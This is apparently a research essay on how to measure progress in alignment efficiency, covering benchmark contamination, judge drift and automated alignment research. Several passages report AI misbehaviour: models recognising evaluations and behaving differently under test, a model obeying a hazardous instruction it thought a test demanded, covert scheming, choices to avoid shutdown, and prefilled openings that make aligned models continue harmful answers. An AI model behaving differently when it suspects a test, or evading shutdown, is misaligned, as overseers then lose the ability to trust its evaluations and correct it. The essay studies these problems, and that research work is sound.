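| LoRRA | Llama 2 7B | 6.6 points | Training the added parameters |
| LoRRA | Llama 2 13B | 13.1 points | Training the added parameters |
| Steering | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 to 27.6 points | Finding the directions, then adjusting activity in every answer |

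On the smaller Llama 2, a one-sentence instruction worked better than training. The steering result looks much stronger, but it comes from a newer and larger model, so the table can't show that steering is the better method. Steering's gains were also largest on facts the model had learned or was given in its prompt, and smaller when the model was pressured to make up statistics.

An instruction adds little computation to each answer, but the total grows with use because the model has to read it every time. Under the earlier rule of 2 operations per parameter for each token, 20 extra tokens take 40N operations in a model with N parameters. Suppose a developer could get the same effect by fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That training would take 6N × 5,000,000, or 30 million N, operations, which is as many as the instruction would use over 750,000 answers. A popular assistant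 would pass that number quickly, while a researcher testing a small model might never reach it.

Developers could also reward a model for admitting its faults. GPT-4o's admissions matched MASK's verdicts often enough to suggest that a short follow-up question could replace some human labels. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that many other models, including the small Qwen 2.5 7B, also admitted to earlier dishonesty when asked. But a model rewarded for each admission might confess to lies it never told, so developers would still need to check some of the answers independently.

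### The missing starting point

We can't calculate an annual rate of improvement from any of these gains, because that requires the cost of training to the same honesty score at two dates. OpenAI published the compute used for InstructGPT's alignment training, about 65 petaflop/s-days, but it measured how often the model made up facts in tasks such as summarization. It couldn't have used MASK, which didn't exist until three years later. Newer leaderboards publish scores without training costs. The costs Artificial Analysis lists, for example, are for running each model on its questions.

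MASK is the best existing test for filling this gap. Its 1,000 public examples have been available since March 2025, researchers were still using them in August 2026, and anyone can run them on old open-weight models. Ren and colleagues have already tested Llama 2, which dates from 2023. A researcher could train that model on increasing numbers of preference labels, as a lab would have done in 2022, and record how many it needs to reach a score of, say, 80%. Repeating this with a recent method on the same model would give a number to compare with the first. Both runs would need to use the same judge model, limit evasive answers and record the compute used. The score should also leave out cases where the model has no clear belief, because otherwise a confused model could be counted as honest.

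AA-Omniscience could do the same for guessing. Most researchers can't see its private questions, but across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. An outside team could therefore use the public questions to measure how much training it takes to bring the guessing rate down to 10% while keeping accuracy above a fixed level.

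Measuring progress on sycophancy requires a test that stays the same from year to year. Anthropic made its false-premise questions harder, so the new scores can't be compared with those for earlier models in older system cards.

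## Do the gains come from alignment methods or from better base models?

A lab that applies a 2026 alignment method to a 2026 base model may need far fewer labels than OpenAI needed for InstructGPT, but the reduction could come from the method, the base model or both. Separating the two effects requires testing the old and new methods on both the old and new base models.

### Crossing methods with base models

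Suppose a researcher applies an old and a new method to an old and a new base model, which makes four combinations. For each one, the researcher adds labels until the model reaches the same target, say 90% harmless responses with at most 5% over-refusal. These label counts are invented:

| | 2022 base model | 2026 base model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 2026 method | 20,000 | 1,000 |

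Changing both the method and the model cuts the number of labels needed 40-fold, or 2.5-fold per year. The new method cuts it 2-fold on the old model and 10-fold on the new one. The new model cuts it 4-fold with the old method and 20-fold with the new one.

If the two improvements were independent, together they would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8, and the new method would need 5,000 labels on the new model. It needs only 1,000. The extra factor of 5 comes from an interaction between the two, because the new method works much better on a strong model.

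There is no single correct way to divide the interaction between the method and the model. Splitting it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives the method a factor of 4.5 (√(2 × 10)) and the base model 8.9 (√(4 × 20)). Reporting the method's annual factor as a range, here 1.2 to 1.8, may be more useful. A lab choosing a method in 2026 cares mainly about the upper figure, because it will use the method on a recent model.

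Some methods need capabilities that the 2022 model may lack. Constitutional methods need a model that can criticize its own answers, and deliberative alignment needs one that can reason about a policy. If the 2026 method never reached the target on the 2022 model, its gain there would be undefined, and the methods could be compared only on the 2026 model.

The closest published experiment measures mathematical ability instead of safety. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with up to eight methods, using the same code and data. The table shows, in percentage points, how three of these methods changed the models' scores on school mathematics problems. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

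| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.2 | +7.7 | +0.6 |
| DPO | +17.9 | +3.8 | +8.0 |
| SimPO | +7.5 | −3.8 | +10.0 |

SimPO was the worst of the three on the smaller models and the best on the largest, so a ranking from one size would have been misleading for another. The reversal is not certain, because a software fault made repeated runs identical, and after fixing it Li repeated only runs on smaller models. The middle model's low starting score also reflects strict answer-format rules, and it scored 62.9% under more lenient ones.

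The experiment compared models of different sizes, not different ages, and all the models had already been through instruction training. It still gives a reason to doubt some reported progress in methods, because none of the 19 DPO variants Li tested did significantly better than the original DPO on the same small model.

### How much of a safety score is ability?

A better base model can raise a safety score even if nobody has worked on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined how closely safety tests track general ability. It put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capability score.

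They then compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. Higher safety scores are always better.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
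| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the top three safety tests were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues found this overlap in about half the safety tests they examined. They call it safetywashing when developers present gains in ability as progress on safety.

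For a target such as a TruthfulQA score, much of the saving in the crossed experiment would probably come from the base model. For sycophancy, a newer base model might make the target harder to reach. If the new method cut the number of labels needed to a tenth on any given model, but the new model raised it fivefold with any given method, a comparison of the two years would show only a twofold gain, even though the method had improved tenfold.

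The cause of the correlations for chat models is unclear, because each developer had also done its own alignment training. But base models' scores correlated with capability at 0.70 on TruthfulQA and −0.66 on sycophancy, close to the figures for chat models. This suggests that pretraining accounts for much of the pattern.

These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later studies suggest the relationship varies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than its smaller one (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better). In the next generation, the larger models did slightly better (1.46 against 1.53). MASK's honesty scores fell as training compute rose, while the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks.

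How closely a safety score tracks general capability also depends on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety tests for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models, so the smaller sample would have given the opposite impression.

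Another of the tests, AgentHarm, scores an agent by how much of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. A more competent base model could therefore look less safe without being any more willing to cause harm. Llama 3.1 8B looked the safest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, and it was also one of the least capable.

### Does pretraining supply the good behavior?

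LIMA (Zhou et al.) concludes that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, better pretraining could explain much of the drop in the number of examples that alignment needs.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task as

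C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with parameters θ

A task is "superficial" for a model if a short program is enough to reach a high score on it. The program may contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt, and its length is measured in bytes. In the experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong results on some tasks. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained often took a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter was enough for the same performance.

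So post-training made it easy to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible. These program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest possible program. They also don't include the work of finding the program, so a 151-kilobyte change could still take thousands of labels to discover. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so harmlessness may not work the same way.

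Some direct evidence on harmlessness comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), in which the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so alignment training mainly had to teach it when to start one. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that shallow changes to how a model chooses its next token were enough for safety, but not for mathematics or truthfulness.

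Pretraining can also influence which action a model chooses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. About 1% of one model's data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

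The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the synthetic documents. On questions from sources that the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

This is the part of the crossed experiment that holds the alignment method fixed and varies the base model. It shows that pretraining has a large effect, but that effect does not come automatically with better general ability. To get it, Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of documents about good behavior, more than the roughly 4 billion used for supervised fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning data focused on misuse and toxicity, while the test was about deception and seeking power, so better-matched fine-tuning data might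 have closed more of the gap.

A base model that behaves better than another before alignment training may not behave better afterwards. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about badly behaved AI. Before alignment training, this model chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but afterwards it chose them less often. They suggest that more exposure to the bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for later training to target.

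Other evidence points to a larger role for post-training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following kept improving as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis doesn't require performance to level off after a few examples.

A power law would, however, make the number of examples very sensitive to the base model. Suppose the error rate after n examples is

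error = c × n^−b

where c depends on the base model and b is the same for all of them. Reaching a fixed error takes n = (c/error)^(1/b) examples. If b is 0.25, a base model with half the value of c needs 2^4, or 16, times fewer examples. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore look like a dramatic improvement in an alignment method.

Developers' choices seem to affect refusals more than scale does. Pretraining may supply most of what a model needs in order to refuse, but the developer still decides what it refuses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models from one family behaved similarly across sizes and generations, but differently from models in other families. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict.

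### Tests that wear out

The crossed experiment also assumes that the target means the same thing for every model, but a test can stop distinguishing between models when their scores are all near its limit. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that harmful compliance on a test of toxic content stayed below 0.12% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while over-refusal rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. With harmful compliance already so low, this test could hardly have shown an improvement in harmlessness.

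A model's training data may also have included the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks, and some of the models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with answers. A 2022 base model cannot have been trained on a test published in 2024, so leaks would favor the newer model in a crossed experiment.

Training a model on test questions can raise its scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), doing so with six ability tests raised a model's average score by 10.8 points over training on clean data. The study didn't include safety tests, but a model could memorize a list of harmful requests in the same way.

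*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. This gives a cautious estimate, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without the leak. Keeping questions private is better, but private questions still need to be replaced as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to leak, which leaves most of the useful information in the hard ones.

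### Judges that change

Most safety tests now use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took the prompts and scoring methods from five safety tests and used all five methods to score 13 models' answers to each set of prompts. On one set of prompts, one scoring method marked 97% of the answers as unsafe and another marked 12% of the same answers. The first counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the second required specific harmful details.

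Changing the scoring method moved the results more than changing the prompts did, although 13 models are too few to be sure. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks, but one in the middle moved across nine positions. The definition of a successful attack can also change within a project. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) first counted any attack that avoided a refusal as a success, then required a harmful answer. Under the stricter definition, the reported success rates fell by a factor of two to three.

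Switching to a newer version of the same judge can also change the scores. Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of judges that graded essays and also found no consistent direction of change.

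Even a small shift in how a judge scores answers could distort an efficiency estimate. Suppose each doubling of the labels raises a model's harmlessness score by 2 points. If a new judge scores the same answers 4 points higher, the method will seem to need a quarter as many labels to reach the same score, although it hasn't changed.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before switching judges. If all the scores have moved together, researchers can adjust them. If the order of the answers has changed, they need to score the old answers again. If the new judge gives nearly every answer the same score, they shouldn't use it. The test has to use safety answers, since the Mistral judge worked on computer code but failed on research proposals.

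Keeping the old judge avoids these shifts but preserves its faults. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges still favored answers for their length or their position in the prompt. If newer alignment methods produce longer answers, a frozen judge that favors length would exaggerate their progress.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's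 older ones.

This measures only whether models can recognize a test. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous robot tasks, gives some evidence on whether recognizing a test changes their behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused this difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate of unsafe behavior would be 36%, compared with 39% if the model never suspected a test. But some tasks may be both easier to recognize as tests and easier to handle safely, which could also explain the difference. In one episode, the model guessed that passing the test required obedience and carried out the hazardous instruction.

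Alignment training may change how often models recognize tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's training to stop models from scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). The training reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator declining to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

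One way to reduce models' awareness of being tested is to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute recreated tasks from real use in a test environment, then recorded how often models mentioned a test unprompted and how well they could identify one when asked. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also try to suppress its awareness of the test and see whether its behavior changes.

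### Safety in the first words

A model can reach a high refusal score without learning much about harm. The aligned Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. When an answer already began with compliant text, the aligned models often continued it, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

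This helps explain why small curated datasets can produce high scores on direct harmful requests. Teaching a model to begin with a refusal may take few examples, far fewer than teaching it to stop partway through a harmful answer. A model trained either way would get the same score on a test that uses only direct requests, so the method with the shallower effect would look more efficient because it needs fewer examples.

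Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues made models harder to misuse by training them on answers that began harmfully and then changed to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced training examples in stages and suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard DPO did, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal activity still signals harm well into an answer, and that a defense can use this signal.

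Prateek Mittal, who worked with Qi on the 2024 study, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for strong defenses but not sufficient. An efficiency target should therefore include several kinds of attack, not just a test of whether the model can recover from a bad opening.

### A minimum specification for a time series

A valid series would need at least the following:

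1. Researchers keep copies of open-weight base models from several years and record when each model's training data ends. They test every method on every base model, including the old ones.
2. They train each combination with at least five different amounts of data, so that they can find where it crosses the target. They repeat each run with different random seeds and give old and new methods the same effort in tuning.
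3. The target sets a minimum rate of harmless responses, a maximum rate of over-refusal and a maximum loss of ability from the base model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) likewise recommends reading harmlessness scores alongside refusal rates. Honesty and refusal robustness need targets of their own.
4. The test questions stay private, and some remain in use when others are replaced, so that old and new versions can be compared. Researchers check for leaks and record the time between a test's creation and each model's training cutoff, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends.
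5. The judge is a downloaded model with fixed instructions, which researchers check against human labels. They save every answer so that a later judge can score the whole series again.
6. The test includes long conversations and attacks with a fixed budget. In the review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the benchmarks used only single exchanges. Researchers also report how often each model seems to recognize the test.
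7. The accounts list human labels and hours, and the compute for generating data, scoring it and training. They also include failed runs, any extra safety text in pretraining and a stated share of the cost of AI judges.
8. The results give the method's gain on each base model and the base model's gain with each method. Where a combination never reaches the target, the table reports "not reached" instead of an extrapolated number.

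Repeated testing can be inexpensive. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) chose each question based on a model's earlier answers, which cut the number of questions about a hundredfold on some benchmarks. Asking fewer questions would also expose less of a private test each time.

The training is also feasible. Four base models, four methods, five amounts of data and three seeds make 240 runs. If each run used a 7-billion-parameter model and as much data as the earlier DPO example, all 240 would take about 1,800 hours on A100 chips if every run needed as much compute as DPO, or about 18,000 if every run needed as much as PPO with eight answers per prompt. Tice and colleagues spent about 20,000 hours on faster H100 chips to pretrain one of their models.

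Human labels for the old methods would be harder to obtain. Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 could supply many of them, but the comparisons have been public for so long that newer base models may have been pretrained on them.

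## How much research effort does a better alignment method take?

Counts of labels, examples and compute don't include the work of inventing a method. In August 2026, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program estimated the cost of some of that work. Teams of five AI agents took an average of 6.4 hours, or about $130 in running costs, to find a training method that beat the best idea from experienced researchers. But AI is also speeding up capabilities research, so cheaper alignment research doesn't mean alignment is catching up.

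### Thirty minutes on one chip

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks and hidden uncertainty. The paper appears to be another version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which covered nine kinds, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

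1. Four agents read the published research and write a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five research agents start work in parallel. Each one picks a method, describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, and writes the training code.
3. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that trains on test questions or on text from a larger model.
4. The code trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.
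5. A separate program scores the trained model. The agents see the scores and each other's findings, but never the test questions, and begin again.

The search lasts up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Each failure has three to five tests, and the score on each is the share of the remaining gap that the method closes:

share closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

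A method that raises a model's score from 50% to 80% closes 60% of the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. For example, closing 60%, 40% and 20% of the gap on three tests gives a score of 36%. If a method makes no progress on one test, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others.

Each failure also has a test that is hidden from the agents. For deception, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, and the hidden test was a different benchmark, DeceptionBench. In all ten cases, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Those methods usually also did better in Petri, an audit in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested over several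 turns.

These rules remove some of the problems that make alignment results hard to compare. All the methods get the same training compute, and none can learn from a stronger model's answers. A higher score at fixed compute is still a difference in performance, not efficiency. But the time the agents take to reach a given score measures efficiency, with research effort as the input.

### Passing the best human idea

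The fixed score in this case was the best result from human researchers. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen's team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents eventually beat the best human score on all seven failures.

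The average of 6.4 hours mixes hard targets with easy ones. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. The agents averaged 8.6 hours on the other four failures, and so only about 3.5 hours on those three.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128. The researchers earned $150 an hour. If all 28 used their full eight hours, their pay came to $33,600, or $4,800 for each failure.

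| For each failure | Researchers | Agents, up to the point of passing the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tried | About 4 | About 20 |
| Could revise after seeing scores | No | Yes |
| Cost of the work | Up to $4,800 | About $130 |
| What the cost covers | Ideas only | Ideas and code |

The figure of 20 is a rough estimate. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure over 48 hours, so at a steady pace they would have tried about 20 in the first 6.4 hours. Training 20 models would add about ten hours on an H200, or about $30 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

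The costs differ nearly 40-fold, but that's not a fair estimate of how much cheaper the research has become. The researchers had no chance to try an idea, see it fail and fix it, which is most of what research involves. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading labs, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

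The agents' final scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores' random error had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. After 20 methods it would already be nearly 4 points too high, so noise may have helped the agents pass some of the human ideas early. The hidden tests give some protection against this inflation, since the agents couldn't use them to select methods.

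One result suggests that, in this setting, the agents gained little from having an experienced researcher choose their starting direction. The team ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores.

### The human work behind the agents

The agents did need published research, most of it by people. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published work, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%. Stopping the agents from reading each other's findings lowered the share from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of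 the drops are unreliable.

The best human idea and the best agent method against deception both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave to a neutral question, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent's method also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, which were meant to teach the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything a user says.

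People also had to prepare the tests. The team read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it, and designed the rules that kept the agents from cheating. The $128 excludes this work and the cost of developing Claude Opus 4.8. As with AI judges, a lab that already has the model can reasonably ignore most of the development cost.

The ability check was also loose. A method could lower a score by 11 to 13 points and still pass, because the samples were too small to detect a smaller loss. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A stricter limit on the alignment tax would have ruled out some of these methods, and the agents would probably have needed longer to find others.

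The study covers only one point in time, so it doesn't provide an annual improvement factor. Researchers could easily extend it by running the same search with agents built on models from different years and recording how much each team of agents spends to reach the same score. If a 2027 model did for $32 what Claude Opus 4.8 did for $128, the cost of this research would have fallen fourfold in a year. Much of that gain would come from better general models, so capabilities research directly improves this part of alignment efficiency.

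### A model aligns a stronger one

Small open models are much easier to experiment on than the models that labs sell. Chen and colleagues therefore also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of ability (158 versus 156). Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods. It also had to address all ten failures at once, without making any of them significantly worse or causing more refusals of harmless requests.

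It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues contrast the 2,400 examples with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used to train the open model Tülu 3 and the 1.4 million human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat. Those sets are 125 and 583 times as large, but the ratios don't measure efficiency gains, because the three projects started from different models and had different targets. The early Claude model had also already had some supervised training on alignment data, and the agent chose its examples using the same kind of audit that produced its final score. Since the agent never got the model to 72%, we don't know what it would have taken to match the released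 model.

The experiment is still encouraging, because labs will need to use models to align more capable ones, and a two-point lead is a small version of that gap.

### Capabilities research has sped up too

The best evidence on the other side comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

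Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the unreleased models.

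An acceleration of 1.9 can't be read as an annual factor, because each step up an index like this one corresponds to a multiplication of compute. Suppose better methods had been cutting the compute needed for a fixed score by a factor of six each year, as in the Rosetta Stone estimate. If their yearly contribution to the index then became 1.9 times as large, the annual factor would rise to about 30 (6^1.9). METR has published no such figure, but the example shows how quickly an old estimate of capabilities efficiency could become too low.

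Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

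Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, so the 80% is best treated as an informed opinion. METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, though. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

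### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in two steps. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Progress in capabilities comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Let s be the share of progress that came from methods before the acceleration. To double the total, methods must improve faster by a factor of

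1 + 1/s

This value is 3 if methods accounted for half of the progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes that both matter equally:

rate of progress in methods ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra thinks the current speed-up may be closer to tenfold, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

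Under the same formula, alignment researchers would make progress √10, or about 3.2, times as fast if AI multiplied their labor by ten and their compute stayed the same. But labor could limit progress more than compute does when an experiment takes only 30 minutes on one chip. If labor had a weight of 0.8 in the formula instead of 0.5, ten times the labor would make progress 6.3 times as fast. Automation could therefore speed up this kind of alignment research more than it speeds up capabilities research.

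Capabilities research may also run short of compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but that one could still appear later. METR found no bottlenecks ahead, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding.

### Six percent of research compute

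Faster researchers help alignment only if some of them work on it and have the compute they need. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

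The figure covers one week at one company, and it measures compute, not staff. Some of the other 94% may go to work that makes models neither safer nor more capable. If safety experiments are small, a safety team could also include a large share of the researchers and still use little compute. The figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic puts sixteen times as much effort into capabilities.

Because safety's share of compute is low, increasing it would probably take little from other research. Under Cotra's formula, doubling the share to 12% would speed up progress in safety methods by 41% (√2). If that compute came evenly from everything else, the other research would slow down by only about 3% (√(88/94)). This assumes that safety research could make good use of the extra compute, which isn't obvious if it mainly lacks labor or good tests.

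One week's figure can't show whether the share is rising. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs regularly disclose how much compute they use for capabilities research and for other research, and that independent auditors check the numbers. These disclosures would supply some of the missing data on how much effort goes into alignment research over time, but labs would also need to report researchers' hours.

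### Does automation favor capabilities?

The main reason to expect this is that capabilities are easier to score. A program can check whether code runs or whether a mathematical answer is correct, and an agent can use the result to improve its next attempt. METR warns that Anthropic's acceleration may be limited to such well-specified tasks. Some alignment tasks are also well specified, and Chen and colleagues deliberately picked failures that already had tests. But an agent can't improve this way if nobody has noticed the failure or worked out how to measure it.

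Feedback can also be much slower, because some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Five agents could try 150 methods in 48 hours because training took half an hour and scoring was quick. If each test took three days, the same agents would need 90 days to try them all. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities because of this slower feedback.

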